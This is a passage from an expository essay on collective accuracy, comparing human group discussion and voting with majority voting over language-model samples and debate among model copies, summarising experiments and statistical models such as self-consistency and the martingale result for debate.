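On the two demonstrative problems together, the number of groups with a correct majority rose from two out of 13 to all 13. This is direct evidence of a very large effect on majority accuracy. The result agrees with an earlier experiment on groups of 11 to 25 people, reported in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017). When Mercier and Claidière reanalysed its data, they found a correct majority in three of 12 groups before discussion and in all 12 afterwards. In the same experiment, people who could see their neighbours' answers but not discuss them improved more slowly.

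Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) argue in *Arguments, more than confidence, explain the good performance of reasoning groups* that the reasons people give matter more than the confidence with which they give them. They cite transcripts suggesting that people change their minds when they understand the argument for the correct answer. Experiments have also found that people later solve similar problems better, which copying an answer would not explain.

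Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins": one person who has the correct answer can convince the whole group. If that always happened, a group of n independent people of competence p would be right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Nine people who are each right 12 per cent of the time, as on the Paul and Linda problem, would be right 68 per cent of the time as a group. A majority vote without discussion would be right only about 0.2 per cent of the time. If each person were right 60 per cent of the time, truth wins would raise the group's accuracy from 73.3 per cent under majority vote to 99.97 per cent. Lost independence does no harm in such cases because people converge on the right answer.

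The festival problems, however, were unusually favourable to discussion. Most people began with the wrong answer, so a majority vote without discussion was almost bound to be wrong in a large group. The experiment shows that discussion can correct a mistaken majority when the right answer is provable, but it provides much less evidence about problems on which the majority is usually right.

The results on factual problems were weaker, and they concern averages rather than votes. Most participants had guessed too few lifts, and discussion moved them in the right direction. On the World Cup question, extreme guesses became more moderate, which made individuals more accurate but did not improve the group's average. In nine of the ten groups with factual problems, people moved more towards the truth than towards the group's original average. Mercier and Claidière conclude that arguments influenced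 them, not only the majority's opinion.

### Hidden profiles

Only one person needs to find an answer that can be proved, but in other decisions nobody can see the best option until several people combine what they know. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced an experimental design for studying such decisions in 1985. In their simulated political caucus, each group member read an incomplete description of several candidates before the group chose one. Together, the descriptions favoured one candidate, but each member's information was biased against that candidate, an arrangement called a hidden profile.

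In a smaller invented example, three people choose between options A and B. B has two advantages, and all three people know both. A has three advantages, but each person knows only one of them. If all the advantages are equally important, A is better by three to two, yet each person sees two points for B and one for A. A vote without discussion is unanimous for B because it counts the shared evidence three times, the kind of overcounting that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe.

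Discussion could reveal that A is better, but even if nobody hides anything or argues in bad faith, shared information is more likely to come up because more people can mention it. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability q, a fact that n people know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.4, each advantage of B comes up with probability 0.78, compared with 0.4 for each advantage of A. The group sees that A is better only if all three of A's advantages come up, which happens with probability 0.064.

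People's initial preferences add to the problem. If everyone arrives favouring B, the group may see little reason to keep talking. Repetition matters too. In 2003 Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek found that groups were more likely to switch from a worse option to a better one when shared information was not repeated.

In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, a hidden-profile experiment with company directors, summarises the meta-analysis as showing that groups often fail to share what individual members know and tend to keep the option most of them preferred at the start.

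This weakens the hope that ordinary conversation will pool a group's evidence, since in the share-and-absorb model nine people with separate evidence had to share about 70 per cent of it just to match a silent vote. But the meta-analysis compares two kinds of group that both talked, so it does not show that discussion is worse than voting. A silent vote always fails in a perfect hidden profile, so groups that talk do better if they succeed even occasionally. *Process gains in group decision making* measures a group's potential by the quality of its members' decisions before they talk, which is a fairer baseline for judging what discussion adds.

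### From estimates to votes

People's estimates can improve without changing how they vote. Suppose five people estimate a quantity at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 200, and the true value is 60. Each then moves halfway towards the group's average, which is also 60. Their new estimates are 35, 40, 45, 50 and 130, so all five have halved their error. But if they vote on whether the quantity exceeds 50, the same four people wrongly vote no both before and after the change.

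If they had exchanged votes instead of estimates, the one person with the right answer would have learned only that four people disagreed. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, tested this difference with a new experiment and a reanalysis of earlier data. They found that exchanging information about yes-or-no questions tends to enlarge the existing majority, whether or not it is right. Groups that start with a wrong majority therefore become less accurate and appear more certain.

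Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, explain this with a model. If people alone are right with probability I, give weight w to other people's choices and see a share x of the group choosing correctly, each person is then right with probability

(1 − w) I + w S(x), where S(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

Under the function S, people respond more than proportionally to a majority. If 60 per cent of others choose an option, S is about 0.69. If I is 0.6 and w is 0.8, a very large group that starts with more than about 47 per cent correct ends with about 91 per cent correct, while one that starts below that level ends with about 14 per cent correct. Yang and Grenier reanalysed data from four experiments and found signs of this split in some of them.

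In this example, the side that wins after people influence each other is nearly always the side that would have won a silent vote. The main loss is that a margin that has grown through imitation is much weaker evidence than the same margin among independent voters. However, people in the model cannot be persuaded by reasons, because their private judgments never change.

*Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting*, a computer simulation, found that influence improves collective judgment when groups vote. But in laboratory experiments on anonymous groups, *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found that accuracy depended strongly on how tricky a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. A difficult question is not necessarily tricky, since people may know that they can't answer it. Most of the learning came from people who had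 admitted they were undecided, and few people are undecided about a tricky question.

We can therefore infer little about majority accuracy from the size of the gains in the estimation experiments, though some of the mechanisms could still apply to votes. If better-informed voters are less willing to change their answers, exchanging views may help, and a dominant member can mislead a group whether it is estimating or voting. The experiments with provable answers and hidden profiles apply more directly, because people chose between options or the researchers counted correct majorities.

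### When discussion beat the vote

Discussion clearly beat majority voting without discussion when most people began with the wrong answer but some had the right one and could prove it. In the French experiments, it also preserved majorities that were already correct. For numerical estimates, discussion in small, separate groups did better than averaging individual answers, and exchanging estimates helped when no one person dominated the network.

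Questions with no available proof, such as forecasts or disputed verdicts, fall between these cases and outright failure. Collins notes in *Group deliberation* that nobody can settle them by explaining the solution. The experiments described here do not establish whether open discussion of such questions would teach people enough to make up for their lost independence. Hidden-profile experiments suggest that it often would not if the necessary evidence were scattered among members, unless they made a deliberate effort to share it.

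The clearest drop in the accuracy of majority votes came when people answered one after another and could see earlier answers. Yang and Grenier report that in experiments by Frey and van de Rijt, this made individuals more accurate but their majority less accurate. Groups making estimates also became less accurate when a central person pulled them away from the truth. In both cases, people saw answers without hearing the reasons for them.

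## How far repeated answers from one model form a jury

On any single question, copies of a language model that receive the same prompt and do not communicate are closer to Condorcet's independent jurors than a human jury is. This is true even though the copies have the same parameters, while people who have never discussed a question can still differ in what they have read and remembered. When the majority of copies is wrong, it is because the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one.

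### Independent draws from one distribution

For a fixed question, prompt and temperature, the model has a definite probability of giving each possible answer, and each sample is a separate random draw. Once those probabilities are known, learning that one sample was correct doesn't help predict the next. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's terms, the votes are independent given the problem, provided the problem includes the model and its prompt.

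As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. The vote therefore settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. The speed depends on the margin γ, the most frequent answer's probability minus that of its closest rival. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a lower limit on the probability that n samples elect the most frequent answer, when A different answers are possible:

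1 − (A − 1) exp(−nγ²/2)

Halving the margin means that the same guarantee takes four times as many samples.

### Two questions with the same competence

With more than two possible answers, whether voting helps depends on how a model's wrong answers are distributed as well as on its competence. Suppose that a model answers each of two questions correctly 35 per cent of the time. On the first, it makes one particular mistake 45 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent of its answers hardly ever coincide. On the second, it gives each of five wrong answers 13 per cent of the time. The table shows how often, as a percentage, a vote picks the correct answer, with ties broken at random.

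| Samples | One wrong answer at 45% | Five wrong answers at 13% | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 25 | 29 | 84 | 57 |
| 101 | 13 | 99.8 | 56 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 50 |

For the question with five wrong answers, the margin is 0.22, and a vote of 101 samples will almost certainly pick the correct answer. The general guarantee is conservative, requiring 257 samples to ensure a 99 per cent chance of a correct vote. For the question with the trap, extra samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. On an equal mix of the two kinds of question, accuracy first rises and then falls back to 50 per cent, much as it did for the earlier mix of easier and misleading questions.

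About 35 per cent of the samples are correct for both of these questions, so a record of which samples were right and which were wrong cannot distinguish them. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) likewise points out that evaluating self-consistency requires knowing which wrong answers match, as well as which answers are right.

### The original result

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency, a method that samples many answers from one model and takes the most common. They suggested that different lines of correct reasoning would lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones would more often lead to different answers. They tested the method on four language models with arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, sampling 40 answers to each problem.

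The largest model, PaLM-540B, improved from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The lower figure came from a single answer per problem, generated by choosing the most probable token at every step. That answer need not be the one the model gives most often, because many lines of reasoning can end in the same number.

The smallest model, UL2-20B, gained much less from voting. On a task that asked whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, it was right 50.4 per cent of the time without voting and 50.5 per cent with it. Such a question has only one possible wrong answer, so voting helps only if the model gets that question right more than half the time.

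The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains self-consistency through the law of large numbers. It says that if a model is right more than half the time, accuracy steadily approaches 100 per cent as samples are added. This is correct for a single question on which the model's competence exceeds one half, but it does not follow for a set of questions on which only its average competence is known to exceed one half.

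### The limit across many questions

Sampling more answers to each question moves the vote's accuracy over a set of questions toward a fixed limit, the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this in *When More Sampling Hurts* and call the limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, the statistical term for the most frequent value.

One test used published answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single sampled answer was right about 27 per cent of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45 per cent by about 64 samples, and further samples made little difference. Yet at least one of 256 samples was correct for 88 per cent of the problems, so the model could produce a correct answer to many problems on which the vote would never choose it.

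Scattered errors account for more than half of the vote's accuracy in this experiment. The model's competence exceeded one half on only 20 per cent of the problems. The vote got another 25 per cent right, even though the model's competence on them was one half or less, because no single wrong answer was as common as the correct one.

The limit was higher for stronger models on easier problems. In another set of published samples, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77 to 87 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 93 to 97 per cent for the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

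### How often voting hurts

On hard questions, voting may lower accuracy more often than it raises it. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. He explored 47 of the questions, fixed his predictions, and then tested them on the other 151.

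| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where voting lowered accuracy, all 198 | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Questions where voting lowered accuracy, 151 held out | 60.3% | 65.6% |
| Average accuracy of one sample, all 198 | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of a 64-sample vote, all 198 | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Voting hurt on most questions, but average accuracy still rose slightly. This is possible because accuracy cannot fall far on a question that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose the model answers two questions correctly 10 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer most of the time, while it answers a third correctly 60 per cent of the time. With unlimited samples, voting lowers accuracy from 10 to 0 per cent on each of the first two questions and raises it from 60 to 100 per cent on the third, so average accuracy rises from 27 to 33 per cent.

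Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the user wants. Voting in Bahuguna's experiment slightly raised the total number of correct answers, although Qwen's average on the held-out questions did not improve. But a user who hoped that voting would be safe on each question was wrong more often than not. The models were weak by current standards, and Llama barely beat the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the exact rates are a poor guide to newer models.

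### Shared difficulty looks like dependence

Copies can answer each question independently and still have strongly correlated results across questions. In the earlier mix of easier and misleading questions, the voters answered each question independently, but their votes had a correlation of 0.375. A correct answer suggests that the question is one of the easier ones, so another voter is more likely to answer it correctly too.

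Bay and Yearick separate the two sources of correlation. If ρ_b is the correlation due to differences in difficulty between questions, and ρ_w is the dependence that remains between samples on the same question, then the total is

ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b) ρ_w

To estimate ρ_w, they compared five separate sessions of the Llama model on MATH-500 and checked whether its success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by more than chance would explain. It hardly did, and they estimated ρ_w at about 0.0007. Their estimate of ρ_b was about 0.40, so nearly all of the correlation came from differences in difficulty between problems. Draws could be independent even with a correlation close to 1, if the model nearly always succeeded on some problems and nearly always failed on the others.

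A correlation of 0.40 limits the effective number of voters to 2.5, so estimating a model's average accuracy on a given kind of question requires more questions rather than more samples of each. But voting can still help beyond two or three samples. On MATH-500, accuracy kept rising until there were about 64. The effective number doesn't reflect this gain because it depends only on how many samples are right, not on whether the wrong ones match.

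Some questions are hard for everyone, so even a panel of unrelated people would have correlated results. The correlation therefore doesn't show that copies are unusually alike. Finding out what else copies share would require comparing them with other voters on the same questions. How often copies make the same mistake also matters for voting.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, this makes them more accurate but also makes their remaining errors more alike. To separate the effect of reasoning from differences in training, Althoubi compared the two modes of Qwen3, an openly released model whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing its parameters. The study tested two sizes of Qwen3 in both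 modes, along with four other models. Each of these eight setups answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

Althoubi measured how alike the errors were by calculating the probability that two randomly picked wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if six of eight samples are wrong, and those six consist of four identical answers and two answers that no other sample gives, the probability is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4.

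Switching reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five sets of problems. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. Reasoning also left fewer problems with errors to compare, and those were probably harder. But the probability also rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems on which both modes made at least two errors. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the main evidence is their consistent direction.

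More similar errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also makes errors rarer. On average, reasoning reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 37 to 14 per cent. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, whether or not the models reasoned. When fewer than half the samples were correct, voting produced the right answer less often for reasoning models (9.8 against 14.4 per cent), but there were too few such problems to rule out chance.

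### Confidence does not repair the vote

If some samples are more trustworthy than others, giving them more weight might let a correct minority win the vote. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by signs of confidence, such as the probability the model assigned to its answer or the length of its reasoning. Across 280 combinations of method, model and problem set, none beat an ordinary vote by a statistically significant amount after correcting for the number of tests. The weighted and ordinary votes chose the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 per cent of the time. Althoubi used eight samples in every test and did not try discarding the least confident ones, so other uses of confidence may still work.

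Bahuguna found a possible reason in one of his models, Qwen. When a sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model still typically gave that sample's answer odds of at least 780 million to one over the next best option. He infers that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it down. Across questions, this confidence was somewhat higher for correct samples than for incorrect ones. He found no such difference among samples for the same question, which is the comparison a weighted vote relies on.

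### Where wrong agreement comes from

When most samples agree on a wrong answer, they might be influencing each other in some hidden way, or the model might be likely to give that answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of this agreement could arise from independent draws. They ran five openly released models on GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics problems, with four runs of 32 samples per question.

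For each run in which the vote was wrong, the researchers used the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated votes by drawing answers independently at those frequencies. In all ten combinations of model and problem set, the simulated wrong votes showed as much agreement as the real ones, or up to 6 per cent more. In further simulations, the researchers traced the small excess to estimating the frequencies from only a few runs.

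Published data from the GPT-4.1 family gave a different result. Independent draws reproduced 81 to 93 per cent of the agreement on GPQA Diamond, but only 59 to 78 per cent on the mathematics problems. However, 53 people had collected those data using their own prompts. Suppose half the prompts lead a model to answer 12 in 90 per cent of samples, and the other half lead it to answer 15 just as often. Each run then shows about 90 per cent agreement, but someone who pools the runs would expect the leading answer to get little more than half the votes. Zhang and colleagues found that variation between runs could more than account for the missing agreement, although their data cannot show that different prompts caused it.

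Their results support treating samples from one prompt as independent draws, but do not show why a model favours a particular wrong answer. The cause could be its training data or a misleading question.

### What agreement shows

Agreement among samples shows how often a model gives its most frequent answer to a given prompt. Drawing more samples with the same prompt cannot change which answer that is, though changing the prompt may. Once it is clear which answer is the most frequent, further votes for it are no longer evidence that it is correct, just as extra jurors add little once a large jury has shown which verdict the shared evidence supports.

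*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives a condition under which agreement guarantees a correct answer. Suppose no single wrong answer accounts for more than 1/L of the model's errors. Then no wrong answer can have a probability above 1/L, so any answer with a higher probability must be correct. For the question with five equally common wrong answers, L is 5 and the threshold is 20 per cent, which is below the correct answer's 35 per cent. For the question with the trap, L is 0.65/0.45, or about 1.44, and the threshold is 69 per cent, so the tempting answer's 45 per cent does not guarantee that it is correct.

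Calculating L requires knowing the correct answer, so a user cannot find the threshold for a new question. Khanbayov and Kurban tested three models on questions about charts and found a median L between 1.33 and 1.50 on the questions where the most frequent answer was wrong. The median threshold was therefore between 67 and 75 per cent, and half of those questions needed a higher one.

Small samples also exaggerate agreement. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the leading answer in a set of eight samples gets 64 per cent of the votes on average.

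Strong agreement among a model's answers can be weak evidence that they are right. In Bahuguna's experiment, when at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed on a question, the most common answer was right 52.5 per cent of the time. For Llama the figure was only 28.6 per cent, though it rests on 35 questions. Stronger models make fewer errors, but those errors can be just as consistent. Bahuguna cites a study of financial questions by another group, also led by a researcher named Zhang. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right about nine times in ten, but in 60 per cent of their errors, at least 80 per cent of the answers to reworded versions of the question agreed.

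Agreement means even less when the answers come from a single line of reasoning. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) interrupted a model at regular intervals as it worked on MATH-500 problems and asked for its current answer. Each answer drew on the same unfinished text as the one before, so the answers were not independent votes. When three answers in a row first agreed without any sign of hesitation, they were correct only 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90.7 per cent when the model finished its reasoning.

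## What debate among copies adds to their vote

Drawing more samples cannot change a model's most frequent answer, but letting the copies read one another's work might. A copy that made a mistake could see the correct solution and adopt it, and the correct answer could then win a vote it would have lost. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some think that a vote taken before the copies read one another's answers accounts for nearly all the accuracy that people credit to debate. Others think that debate adds accuracy beyond that vote, provided that the copies can recognise a correct argument.

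Much of the dispute concerns a theorem that Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote*. It states that debate does not change a copy's average chance of being right if copies merely count one another's answers. Defenders of debate mostly accept the proof but reject one of its assumptions.

### Why expected belief stays constant

In the model behind the theorem, an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, one for each possible answer. They work like votes the agent has already counted. Answer 1 is the correct one, and A is the total of the numbers. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random probabilities that add up to 1, and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, its chance of answering correctly is p = α₁/A. A larger total A means a firmer belief. An agent with the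 numbers 6 and 4 is as likely to be right as one with 60 and 40, but a few new votes will change the first agent's belief much more.

In each round of debate, the agent reads N answers, including its own last one, and adds 1 to the matching number for each of them. This is the correct Bayesian update for someone who regards the answers as independent draws from the probabilities they want to learn. If c of the answers are correct, then

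new p = (α₁ + c) / (A + N)

Each agent j is correct with its own probability pⱼ, so the expected value of c is the sum of these probabilities. The theorem needs a symmetry condition, which is that the average of pⱼ over the answers an agent reads must equal that agent's own p. The expected value of c is then Np. Since α₁ equals Ap,

expected new p = (Ap + Np) / (A + N) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. In any one debate, the agents' belief in the correct answer may rise or fall depending on which answers they happen to draw, but its expected change is zero.

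The condition holds for copies that start with the same belief and all read each other, because they always see the same answers and so keep identical beliefs. It also holds for a copy that rereads only its own answers. It can fail if copies are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours, since their beliefs then drift apart. Even then, if the copies start with the same belief, each copy's average belief over all possible debates stays at its starting value, because its expected belief is still a weighted average of earlier beliefs, with weights fixed in advance.

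### Agreement can grow without accuracy

An urn with three green balls, for the correct answer, and two red balls, for a wrong one, illustrates the effect on a vote. Three copies each draw a ball, note its colour and put it back. They add five more balls of the same colour for each ball drawn, and then each copy draws again. In the model, each copy starts with the numbers 0.6 and 0.4, so a single answer counts for as much as all of the copy's initial beliefs.

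If all three copies draw green, the urn ends up with 18 green balls and two red ones, and the chance of drawing green rises to 0.9. The chance is 0.65 after two green draws, 0.4 after one and 0.15 after none. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these chances average 0.6, the same as before. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Rounds of debate | Each copy correct | All three correct | All three wrong | Majority correct |
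|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 21.6 | 6.4 | 64.8 |
| 1 | 60.0 | 29.5 | 12.0 | 62.6 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 31.5 | 13.6 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 60.0 | 32.4 | 14.3 | 61.9 |

The copies agree increasingly often, but they also all agree on a wrong answer more than twice as often as at the start, and their majority becomes less accurate. The debate itself created a common cause, the urn. After three rounds, the correlation between the copies' results is 0.26, which makes the three copies equivalent to about two independent voters.

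The model implies that debate makes the final vote slightly less accurate when the copies are usually right. On misleading questions, debate makes the vote more accurate. If the urn starts with two green balls and three red ones, three rounds of debate raise the majority's accuracy from 35.2 to 38.1 per cent. On a set with both kinds of question, the two effects can roughly cancel out.

Real copies may follow a majority more strongly than the model allows. According to Choi and colleagues, Estornell and Liu (2024) showed in *Multi-LLM Debate* that debating language models often converge on the majority opinion, even when it is a common misconception. This would break the assumption that each answer adds the same fixed weight. In the extreme case, all the copies adopt the majority of their first answers. The final vote is then the same as the first-round vote, as it was for the people who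 listened equally to one another. Individual accuracy no longer stays constant, but the debate favours the popular answer, whether or not it is true.

### Five copies on seven sets of questions

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a model on arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense, completing short passages, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two texts. They compared the first-round vote with three kinds of debate, each lasting two, three or five rounds. In the first kind, every copy read all the others' answers, in the second, each copy read only some of them, and in the third, a central agent combined the answers. All the copies revised their answers at the same time. The table shows average accuracy over the seven test sets.

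| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| First-round vote | 0.769 | 0.724 |
| Best debate variant | 0.738 | 0.699 |
| Best debate with a central agent | 0.667 | 0.609 |

Voting clearly beat debate on average, even though two rounds of debate require three times as many responses as a vote. But for Qwen, the vote's whole advantage came from arithmetic (0.99 against 0.76 for the best debate variant) and school mathematics (0.94 against 0.89). On the other five sets, that debate variant was slightly ahead, at 0.703 to 0.691. Llama's first-round vote still beat its best debate variant on those five sets, at 0.661 to 0.646. Each set had only 100 to 300 questions, so small differences on any one set may be due to chance.

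The larger Qwen2.5-32B gave much the same result. The vote scored 0.943 on school mathematics and the best debate 0.940, and both scored 0.867 on completing passages. Three copies of GPT-4, the only commercial model in the study, scored slightly higher with a vote on arithmetic (0.997 against 0.987) and slightly higher with debate on common sense (0.879 against 0.872). Choi and colleagues also gave the Qwen2.5-7B copies different roles, such as doctor, lawyer or programmer, so the members of a group differed only in their instructions. The vote still scored higher on school mathematics (0.937 against 0.890), but debate scored higher on medicine (0.842 against 0.824).

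Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how software extracts the final answer. When Choi and colleagues used an older extraction rule on school mathematics, debate scored 0.753 and the vote 0.670. When they told each copy to put its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 0.887 and the vote 0.940. Some earlier reports that debate beats voting may therefore reflect answers that the software failed to read.

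To test the theorem, they tracked the average accuracy of individual copies over five rounds of debate and described the results as essentially flat. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy moved by about a point or less on four of the seven sets. On the other three, where the results departed most from the theorem, accuracy fell by about five points on both arithmetic and school mathematics, and from 0.494 to 0.405 on formal logic.

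The measurements also seem to start too late. They begin at round 1, but in the paper's formulas the first answers are round 0. If the numbering is consistent, the measurements leave out the effect of the first exchange, which may be the largest. A single Qwen agent averaged 0.814 on arithmetic, but the five agents averaged only 0.540 in round 1.

Choi and colleagues then tried to make debate favor correct answers. In one version, any copy that gave a correct answer had to keep it for the rest of the debate, which raised Qwen's average accuracy to about 0.83 after five rounds. This method is impractical because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how much a debate could gain if copies changed only their wrong answers. Two usable versions made copies stick more closely to the majority of the previous round. After two rounds, these averaged about 0.76, compared with 0.73 for ordinary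 debate, but that was no better than the first-round vote.

### Debate compared with thinking again

Copies in a debate read each other's answers and also get another chance to think, so comparing their final vote with their first-round vote cannot separate the two effects. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) added a reflection control, in which copies see only their own earlier answers when they revise. In both the debate and the control, three copies of one model answered and then revised their answers over three rounds.

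The researchers assembled 2,400 questions, divided equally among three categories: knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgment, and safety and refusal. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer, which in some cases is an expected behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. They drew most of the questions from existing collections and had Claude Opus 5 write the other 610. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

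The accuracy figures cover only questions with a reference answer and a fixed list of options, and only those where the software could read every copy's first and last answers. On these, debate raised Qwen's majority accuracy from 88.0 to 89.2 per cent and Gemma's by the same 1.2 points. Llama's rose from 77.3 to 77.8 per cent, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Including unreadable answers would have produced a gain of about three points, but mostly because first answers were unreadable more often than later ones.

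Even the smaller gain may overstate what debate adds. Batra and colleagues call the vote compute-matched, but they describe it as the majority of three first answers, while a three-round debate produces twelve answers. A vote among twelve samples might have produced some of the extra point without debate.

Llama's average also combines a gain on safety questions, where accuracy rose from 73.9 to 78.1 per cent, with a loss on knowledge questions, where it fell from 75.7 to 71.6 per cent. Batra and colleagues report that Qwen's gains came mainly from academic reasoning problems, where accuracy rose by 15 points, and that accuracy elsewhere stayed the same or fell. That would fit the experiments with people, in which discussion helped most when someone could prove the answer. But Qwen gained only 1.1 points across all knowledge questions with readable answers, and academic reasoning problems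 make up a large part of those questions. The 15-point figure may therefore include questions whose first answers were unreadable.

Debate clearly led to higher accuracy than reflection for only one model, Llama, and this was because reflection had made Llama worse. Under Choi and colleagues' theoretical model, reflection should not change the majority's accuracy, because copies that reread only their own answers stay independent and keep the same average competence. The result suggests that asking a model to reconsider can change its accuracy even when it learns nothing new.

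### More wrong unanimity

Debate had a more consistent effect on how often all three copies agreed on a wrong answer. For Qwen, this happened on 6.6 per cent of questions after reflection and 9.8 per cent after debate, an increase of 3.1 points when calculated from unrounded figures. For Llama, the figures were 11.8 and 19.2 per cent, an increase of 7.4 points. For Gemma, the increase was 3.6 points.

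Debate can make the copies unanimously wrong more often even while it makes their majority vote more accurate. If two copies are wrong and one is right, the majority is already wrong, so persuading the third copy to join them doesn't lower accuracy, but it does remove the dissenting vote that would have been a warning. Someone who sends a question to a human expert whenever the copies disagree would miss more errors after a debate than after reflection.

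Most of the agreement came from the minority adopting the majority's answer. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer in 76 per cent of cases for Qwen, 73 per cent for Llama and 83 per cent for Gemma. When the first-round majority was wrong, debate ended with unanimous agreement on the same wrong answer 76 per cent of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54 per cent for Qwen and 43 per cent for Llama under reflection.

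The researchers continued the debates for twelve rounds on 600 of the questions and calculated the effective number of voters from the correlation between the copies' results, using only questions on which the copies initially disagreed. Three debating copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. Even independent copies can look correlated because some questions are harder for all of them, as the samples from single models showed. That cannot explain this gap, because both conditions used the same questions.

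By the twelfth round, 94 to 99 per cent of the initially divided groups had become unanimous in debate, compared with about 36 per cent under reflection. Most debates settled in the first round, after which no copy changed its answer in 90 per cent of Qwen's debates, 88 per cent of Gemma's and 70 per cent of Llama's.

In the twelfth round, on questions where Qwen's copies had disagreed, they were unanimously wrong 40 per cent of the time after debate and 21 per cent after reflection. This comparison is based on only about 45 groups, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

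### Do copies weigh what they read?

Debate can do better than counting votes only if the quality of an argument affects whether a copy accepts it. To find when a copy switches answers, Batra and colleagues took responses in which one had switched and cut them off after it had read the others' messages but before it had written any reasoning. They then forced an immediate answer by adding the opening of the final answer line and checking which option the model gave the highest probability.

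In debate, this forced answer already matched the answer the copy went on to give in 65 per cent of Qwen's switches, 52 per cent of Llama's and 49 per cent of Gemma's. Under reflection, the figures were 22, 35 and 13 per cent. When a copy switches during a debate, it has often chosen its new answer before it writes the reasoning for it.

A second test suggests that the copies do more than adopt each other's answers. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen only the other copies' reasoning, with the final answer line removed, it moved more than twice as far towards the copies' answer as when they showed it only the final answer. A model processes an argument while reading it, so it could in principle have judged the argument before writing anything.

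Other results suggest that a copy's judgment depends on more than the argument it reads. When the researchers labelled another copy's message as the reader's own earlier opinion, without changing a word, all three models gave it considerably more weight. Moving the message to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. The models also gave more weight to a source with a strong stated record on similar questions than to one with a poor record. The record mattered more than whether the source was a professor or a member of the public. Considering a track record may be sensible, but a label cannot make identical text from the same model more reliable.

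### When a correct minority can win

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, reject the assumption that copies only count answers. They first work out where any gain over the first-round vote must come from. Let V be the share of questions on which that vote is correct. On a further share H, the vote is wrong although at least one copy has the correct answer, and on the remaining share M no copy has it. If debate recovers a fraction R of the questions in H, solves a fraction I of those in M and spoils a fraction L of those in V, then

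Gain = H R + M I − V L

Suppose the vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, and at least one copy has the correct answer on 20 of the other 30. If debate corrects eight of those 20 and one of the ten that no copy got right, but makes four of the 70 wrong, accuracy rises by five percentage points. If it makes nine of the 70 wrong, accuracy doesn't change. A good first-round vote is hard to improve because debate has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones it could change.

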